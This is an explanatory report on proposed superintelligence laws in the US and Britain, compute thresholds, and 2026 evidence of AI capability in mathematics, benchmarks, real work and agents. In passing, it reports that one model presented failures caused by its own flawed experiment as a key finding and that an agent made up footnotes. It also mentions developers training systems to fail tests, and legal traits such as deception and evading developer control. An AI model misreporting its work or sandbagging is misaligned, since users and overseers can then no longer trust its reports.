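Developing a superintelligence, either intentionally or while reckless about the risk, would be a crime. Meaning to do good would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill would count as helping to develop a superintelligence, and if the skill did materially improve, the court would presume a substantial risk. Deliberately pursuing an accelerant would be an offence in itself. For these crimes, a person could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model's weights, unless it needed them as evidence.

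Under ControlAI's draft, running a system that has a precursor skill is not an offence, although the home secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months at a time. The Sanders–Casar text goes much further by banning possession. ControlAI's draft also does not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company that trained its models entirely in Texas would be largely unaffected until it operated one in Britain. The draft seems to cite the wrong subsection when it sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), which only requires the minister to review a document. The intended offence is presumably ignoring the required precautions, which appears two subsections later.

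### How much depends on a few words

Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks and does better than people on 45, equally well on 10 and worse on 45. It meets the cognitive test in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because it matches or exceeds people on 55 tasks, a majority. The reported wording of the Sanders–Casar bill omits "match", so the system stays legal under that bill's test because it exceeds people on only 45. If the next version does better than people on six of the tied tasks, it will exceed them on 51 and fall under the bill's criminal ban. Omitting "match" may therefore delay the ban only until the developer's next release.

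"Match" also stretches the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". Bostrom uses the term for systems that greatly exceed people, while systems that only equal them are usually called AGI. The two lawmakers' wording of 3 September would therefore have banned much of what others call AGI under the name of superintelligence. All of the wordings leave it unclear whether the comparison is with the general population or with people who have the skill in question.

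The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't list the domains it covers, so whether a system meets the "most domains" test depends on how somebody divides up human thought. A system that excels at medicine could be credited with one domain, or with dozens if cardiology, radiology and other specialties count separately. The phrase "domains or tasks" also allows two ways to count, and a prosecutor could pick whichever came out above half. The earlier "broad range" avoids the counting but lowers the bar, since a third of all domains might already qualify. Anthropic's "most disciplines" has the same weakness as "most domains", but it appears in a letter to the White House, which carries no prison penalty.

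The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" close a loophole. Without them, a developer could switch off one trait, sell the system as harmless, and leave the customer to switch it back on. The definition therefore covers what someone could easily make a system do as well as what it already does. What counts as easy depends on who is making the change, since a laboratory with the weights and a large computing budget can easily make changes that a customer can't make at all. It also depends on when. If researchers discover an easy way to make old models work unsupervised for a week, a model that nobody has changed for a year could immediately meet the legal definition of superintelligence.

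### Three systems under the three bills

Whether today's best public models match people at most cognitive tasks is disputed, so they may or may not be superintelligence under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The classification would make no practical difference, because the models' developers would have to join the testing programme anyway. That requirement would apply because the models very probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though companies seldom publish the figure. The dispute hardly matters under the Sanders–Casar bill either, because one precursor trait is enough and the sponsors attribute at least two to current models.

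Under the British bill, by contrast, a current public model is probably not a superintelligence, because nobody has shown that one could defeat the police or the army by itself. People could keep using it, but the company that made it would face legal difficulty if it worked in Britain on a successor that was materially better at hacking.

The bills differ most on a system that is expert at cyberattack and useless at everything else. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it isn't superintelligence because it covers only one domain, and if its training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the bill wouldn't cover it. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban it as a precursor, whatever its size. Under ControlAI's draft, it has a precursor skill if it works without meaningful human direction. If it could also shut down the army's communications, it would probably count as a full superintelligence, even with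 no other skills. The draft also binds the Crown, so Britain's intelligence services could not lawfully build one.

An assistant might equal people at every kind of thinking but only answer questions, without being able to open a file or send a message. It would lack the autonomy that the Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires, but the definition also covers systems that can "easily be modified" to qualify. Turning a chatbot into an agent is not hard, though the assistant would still need the self-modification trait. Under the Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September, the assistant would have counted as a superintelligence, but the word "exceeds" now excludes it because it only equals people. The precursor ban would probably still cover it, since an adviser as good as a human chemist could help to design a chemical weapon.

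All the skills in the British draft require independence, but a system counts as independent even where the human's part is "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". An assistant that can talk an obedient beginner through a cyberattack, command by command, therefore has the cyberattack skill. This is sensible drafting, because a machine that tells a person which commands to enter may be no safer than one that enters them itself.

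### Laws that count operations instead

The laws that legislators have passed do not rely on the concept of superintelligence. They apply to developers based on training compute, and require those developers to deal with specified risks.

| Measure | Operations used in training | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk": testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
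| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; published safety frameworks if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ | Compulsory federal testing | In committee |
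| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ or more | Pause, then a federal charter | Introduced |
| British bill | No figure in the draft | Suppliers keep records | Campaign group's draft |

Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days and the American thresholds of 10²⁶ in about 116, so the European threshold covers many more models.

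In the EU, passing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general models. Because this test compares models with other models, it doesn't have to specify which humans to compare them with.

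California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model acting in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

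Compute is a poor proxy for ability, as critics of these thresholds argue. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. If that efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and the American laws would no longer cover it, even though its abilities would be the same. A specialised hacking model might never reach the threshold, while a wasteful project could cross it and produce a mediocre model. Training compute also does not reflect how long a model thinks before it answers, and longer thinking can improve its results a good deal.

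The argument for a compute threshold is that no other measure is so easy to know in advance. Two honest engineers will get roughly the same number, whereas they might argue for years over what counts as "most domains". The damage a bad proxy does also depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. In California, the developer has to write documents and report accidents, so a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, crossing a threshold ten times lower would stop the work altogether, so the crudeness of the measure matters much more.

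Lawmakers can also change these thresholds and definitions, some more easily than others. The European Commission can amend its threshold by itself. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution. That process may be slow for a figure that goes out of date so quickly.

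### Does the American ban outlaw systems that people already use?

Reason's main complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill is that its definition of superintelligence already covers today's models. The sponsors themselves said in the press release announcing the bill that these models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the clause does not qualify "automate". He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

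A court would want to know what a particular model can do, and a press release doesn't prove that. The sponsors could also answer that the bill is meant to cover existing systems, since it makes little sense to ban a trait as dangerous and exempt the systems that already have it. Sanders and Casar's proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect developers to remove the trait and carry on. Removal would work better for hacking than for AI research, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics will be useful for building AI whatever its owner does.

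The reply is also hard to reconcile with how Casar presented the bill. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of medical breakthroughs. A ban on possessing any system with one of the six traits could apply to hospitals and universities that run an open-weight model on their own machines. Much depends on how a court would interpret the traits. Poker programs bluff, for example, which could count as deception, but probably no one wants to imprison the people who write them. A severity threshold for each trait would solve most of these problems, as would giving existing owners time to comply.

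Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse the ban. He asked for a more measured approach.

### Can anyone test for an outcome in advance?

The objection to ControlAI's definition is that no developer could know beforehand whether it was breaking the law. Nobody can test whether a system would defeat the police by letting it try. Testers can measure parts of the danger, for instance by having the system attack a copy of a government network, but the full danger depends on how real officials would respond. A criminal law is supposed to tell people what is forbidden before they do it, but under this definition people may not be certain that a system is forbidden until it has done damage.

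Defenders can point out that the law often punishes people for creating a risk, as when dangerous driving is an offence even if the driver hits nobody. An outcome is also hard to game, whereas a developer facing a ban based on test scores could train the system to fail the test. Most importantly, the bill's everyday duties depend on precursor skills, which testers can measure, rather than on the outcome. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions and could prescribe methods of evaluation. Individuals also have a defence if they can show they did not intend any such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

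This answers the charge of uncertainty fairly well, but the word "material" is itself hard to apply. An improvement in a skill is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase, and the prescribed tests would be evidence of that but not conclusive. Improving one skill can also improve another. A model that gets better at finding software faults in order to repair them also gets better at exploiting them. The draft's precautions must therefore cover harmless abilities that are likely to improve a forbidden one. Read strictly, that could include general programming skill. A developer in Britain could then improve its models only in areas unrelated to computers, persuasion, money or engineering, which comes close to a freeze on frontier development.

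California's SB 53 also defines catastrophe by its results, but it requires large developers to assess the risk and publish how they manage it. An uncertain forecast is a weak basis for a life sentence, but it is a normal part of a risk assessment.

### A ban on self-improvement alone

In November 2026 Casar began to argue for a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X a day after an outside evaluator estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone for the new Congress, which he thought might win some Republican support. Such a bill would avoid the hardest definition, because nobody would have to decide whether a machine was smarter than people.

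The ban would still need a definition of self-improvement. When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research. Read literally, that trait covers a programming assistant that saves an AI researcher several hours a day.

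The clause on accelerants in ControlAI's bill is more exact. It forbids pursuing AI that does a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Researchers could still use AI as heavily as they liked, as long as a person gave approval before each of those stages.

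The draft's weak point is its treatment of human approval in automated research. For precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research has no such wording. A company could let its models plan the next generation of models, have an employee approve the plans without reviewing them, and stay within the law.

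## Reasoning at or above the best human experts

The first property in Anthropic's definition is an intellect that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In November and December 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had defeated people for decades or longer. Yet in a November test, none of six recent models could do any of the everyday tasks of one small research group to the standard it expects of its staff. Both facts make sense if "exceeding human reasoning" is really four separate claims:

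- *Peak*: the best result a system can reach, given many attempts and plenty of computing power.
- *Breadth*: how many fields it can do this in.
- *Reliability*: how often its work is right or usable.
- *Judgement*: whether it can tell which questions are worth asking and which results matter, and notice when its own work is poor.

A Nobel Prize rewards peak performance in one field. It also indirectly rewards judgement, since a great discovery usually depends on choosing a good question, though some people are just lucky. It doesn't reward breadth or reliability. Kary Mullis, who won a share of the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Anthropic's phrase "most disciplines" adds breadth to the Nobel standard but not reliability, so a system could meet the definition and still often be wrong.

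### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It is about prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and the formula overestimates this by about 1,700. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, and at one billion it is at most about 26,000.

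Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he released it as 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that three months earlier Claude had only made progress on a related problem.

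*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge described how they did it. The proof grew out of work on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version in the twentieth century, and around 1970 Sergei Stepanov found a fairly elementary method for it. The easier version reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, meaning that it is zero there many times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity. If each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions.

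This doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because checking multiplicity involves differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that had worked in a toy problem, and he steered the search to a setting where they might work again. The ideas from the toy problem led him and Claude to a substitute for multiplicity, a chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude then suggested that the chain would need about √X links to deal with the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

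Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion and much of the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that the work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people wrote over several years. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone.

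A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs two kinds of check. A program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Somebody must also confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembles it (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes both checks. Separately written tools compared the proof's conclusion with the vetted statement in Mathlib. An independent rebuild reproduced the proof byte for byte, and several checking programs accepted it. Records that Andrew Sutherland keeps at MIT show that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it the day after the announcement.

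The hypothesis is therefore true, but mathematicians can't yet explain why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### Other results, some with much less human help

Four more results from the second half of 2026 show how much the human share varies:

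- **The invariant subspace problem.** When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*
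- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** An internal OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated 4 December. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.
- **Minimum spanning trees.** The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, such as the least cable that joins every house in a town. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the result themselves,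 as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- **The HAWK signature scheme.** HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. No one had yet deployed it.

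Marcus' point about human guidance is right for the Riemann proof but much less convincing for the spanning-tree algorithm, whose human authors say the main ideas weren't theirs. He also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, as a special-purpose feat that didn't generalise. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and business plans.

AI has had other successes in mathematics too. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and fully formulated the result in Lean. A month later the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams. Developers announce their successes but seldom publish a full list of failed attempts, so these results are good evidence of peak ability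 in mathematics but not of how often a model succeeds on hard problems.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game

Models have read a great deal of mathematics, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well they learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error earns little. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), when the test came out in March, people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

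In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz gives in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored 79% on the standard setup, he reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

A setup is the software that connects the model to the game. It presents the screen in a form the model can read, determines how much of the earlier game the model can look back on, and may let it take notes or run code. A poor setup can hide a model's ability, just as a person who had to play from written descriptions and forgot everything after fifty moves would do badly without being any less intelligent. But a tailored setup can do some of the model's work, for example by prompting it to try each control once before doing anything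 else.

Astra's 100% shows what the model can do with suitable support. The standard score is better evidence of how it performs without tailored support, and is fairer for comparing companies. Even that score rose from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months, so unfamiliar puzzles no longer clearly separate people from AI. The games are still much tidier than most work, because a player always finds out whether it has won.

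### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested models on work with no clear-cut measure of success. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with definite answers because they have to be quick to run and easy to grade. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the group, gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three.

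Epoch then built a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the output against lists of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

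*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so those benchmarks did not capture whatever caused the 17-point gap in this round.

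An average of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work is automated. Hong and colleagues explain that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every October output. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful research assistant would have suspected the experiment first.

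The November weaknesses were similar. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last fault may be the most serious, because a system that cannot recognise better work will not improve its own much by revising it.

The study covers only a few tasks at one organisation, and the staff who set the standard have a stake in the result. Even a Nobel Prize winner in physics might well fail to produce a chart in Epoch's house style. Epoch also removed a basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test leaves out some of the work that models do well. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can excel at mathematics without being a dependable junior researcher.

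### Jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that one system is above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find no harder. An older name for part of the pattern is Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. In February, one of the agents Ho tested moved the text of a finished article into a web publishing tool but made up the footnotes.

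AI abilities are jagged, or uneven across tasks, for at least two reasons. First, developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can score each attempt, and essays are hard to score. Second, developers favor work where there is more money to earn. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Jobs multiplied by pay comes to roughly nine times as much for software engineering as for writing.

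The pattern also varies between models. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The gaps are also becoming harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tested Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded that the remaining problems were no longer simple errors (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He asked it to recreate a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading, as something fun. It researched all 35 major works and what Auden had written about them. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and the next included a children's game about ringing bells. Fable corrected each fault within minutes after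 he pointed it out, but had not identified any of them itself. Mollick could not always tell whether he was seeing a weakness, a difference in taste or the result of his own vague instructions.

Poor judgement can also cost users money. *DAYJOB* (Surge AI, 2026), a test of tax work, describes a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly replied that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. Surge sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models still need both, but a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline.

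People's abilities are jagged too, as Mullis's were, but employers know roughly which human abilities go together. Someone who can write a legal brief can almost certainly attach it to an email. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and each new release changes the pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A model's impressive result in one field is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

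### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Checking matters so much because it makes an unreliable system reliable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, the user has 300 plausible arguments, about three of them correct, and no quick way to tell which.

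According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, responded to the Riemann proof by predicting that its methods would work for "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky fears that this includes building better AI. Marcus thinks the proof is little evidence of what AI can do in medicine, biology or business, because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. Both expect AI to do best where people can test the answer, but they disagree about how often that is possible.

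**Biology** falls in between, because laboratories can test predictions, but the tests are slow and expensive. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 helped to design 322 proteins for a laboratory to make and test, and that 35, about 11%, attached to their intended targets. This is notable because GPT-6.2 is a general model, not one built for proteins. But attaching to a target is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the figure alone doesn't show whether human designers would have done better. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that biologists now say they use language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, but for jobs such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a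 share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, so even prize-winning results don't require general intelligence.

**Engineering** designs can sometimes be checked very well with tools such as circuit simulators, but others, such as bridge designs, are very slow to check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, another case of jaggedness. The ranking doesn't show how any of the models compares with a human engineer.

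The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators to compare AI work with that of paid professionals on 240 freelance projects, including architecture and computer-aided design, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had matched or beaten the professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, Claude Fable 5 fell short on most projects, even though it was compared with ordinary professionals rather than prize winners.

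**Social science** has the weakest evidence. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research and do original work on it. He and Mowshowitz both judged the result favourably, with Mowshowitz calling it interesting and useful, but this was only one exercise. Epoch's tasks may be a better guide, since much of its work is a kind of social science that involves gathering data about an industry, interpreting it and deciding what matters. The models did poorly on those tasks because their judgement was weak. Economists can rarely rerun events to see who was right, so a model has far less to learn from than it does in mathematics.

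### Could an AI have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test for AGI that focuses on judgement. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

Most of the ideas and observations behind general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and realised that a person in free fall feels no weight. Riemann and others had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory could explain, by about 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein had also calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight, but got about half the right value.

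The system would have to see that these things belonged together, and to abandon a promising first answer. Once it had the right equations, it could quickly check them against Mercury's orbit, because the theory gives the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustment. Finding the equations is the hard part, because nobody had written down general relativity as a problem in the way that Riemann wrote down a precise statement for mathematicians to prove. Experimenters who asked for a theory of gravity based on curved space would give away the most important idea.

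The test would also be hard to run fairly. Modern models train on far more text than exists from before 1911, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data. One misdated textbook in that data could give away the answer. If the system produced a thousand theories, people who already know the right one could pick it out more easily than people in 1911 could have. Even experts misjudge which results matter. Einstein, for example, received his Nobel Prize for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity.

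The achievements of 2026 were mostly answers to questions that people had already posed. Judging which problems are within reach is a separate skill, and Claude has shown some weakness in it. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude, asked about the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis given a particular level of effort and 40 days, put it at 0.05%. Human experts did not do well either. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

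### Do today's systems have this property?

Judged by their best results, AI systems now match or exceed the best human experts in mathematics and theoretical computer science, sometimes with little human help. But Anthropic's definition requires this in "most disciplines", and of the four it lists, the evidence is strong only for mathematics and computer science. The evidence in biology is promising but early, and in engineering, ordinary professionals still outperform AI systems in the best direct comparison. Nobody has yet shown that any system fully meets this part of the definition.

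This verdict could soon be out of date. Internal models produced the invariant subspace and Poincaré results, while Epoch and Mollick tested models that were public or about to be, so the developers may already have systems with better judgement than these tests showed. Anthropic's definition doesn't require reliability, so a few discoveries in biology or engineering on the scale of the Riemann proof would satisfy it without showing that a system can be trusted with ordinary work.

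## Working through a computer for hours, days or weeks

The second and third properties in Anthropic's definition, using every computer interface and working independently for long periods, are separate abilities. A programming agent may work for a week entirely in text, while another agent might be able to navigate any website but lose track of its task after twenty minutes.

### How an agent works

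An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The model produces only output, and the program turns that output into actions. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why some invoices show the wrong tax:

1. **Goal.** The program gives the model the owner's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as "open a file" or "run a command".
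2. **Observation.** The model receives something to look at, perhaps a list of the shop's files or a picture of the screen.
3. **Choice of action.** The model works out what to try first and settles on opening the file that calculates tax.
4. **Tool call.** It writes that action in a fixed format, and the program carries it out.
5. **Result.** The program passes back the contents of the file, or an error message if the file is missing.
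6. **Memory.** The program adds the action and its result to a running record, which the model reads before it chooses again.
7. **Next step.** The loop repeats until the model declares the job finished, puts a question to the owner, or reaches a limit on time or money.

Asking the owner a question is one of the actions the model can take, but usually nothing in the loop forces it to stop when it is unsure.

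Memory is a weak point on long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a week's work soon exceeds that limit. The program then replaces old entries with a summary, or the model keeps notes in a file. If the summary leaves out the owner's remark that exports are tax-free, the agent may spend the next day wrongly adding tax to export invoices.

People are still giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, during the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and these figures don't show whether Codex completed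 the tasks successfully.

### Using the same screens as a person

If a program accepts typed commands, an agent can operate it by sending them. Otherwise the agent has to use the screen as a person would. It receives a screenshot, names a point to click, and gets another screenshot showing the result. This is slower and more error-prone, since a button may be tiny or a page may still be loading. Anthropic's definition includes screen use because much office software doesn't accept typed commands.

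The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. When researchers released it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, which is now several releases old, scored 75% on a corrected version of the test.

The human figure is a modest standard because it comes from computer science students who had not used the programs before. An employer would not keep an experienced purchasing clerk who got a quarter of the orders wrong. Most OSWorld tasks are also short, and few involve audio or live video, which the definition lists alongside the mouse and keyboard.

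### How METR measures the length of a task

The usual measure of sustained work is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, most often 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they were paid extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three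 people succeeded in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours.

Next, an agent attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With the slope stated per doubling of task length, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h ÷ t)))

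- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- e is the constant 2.718…

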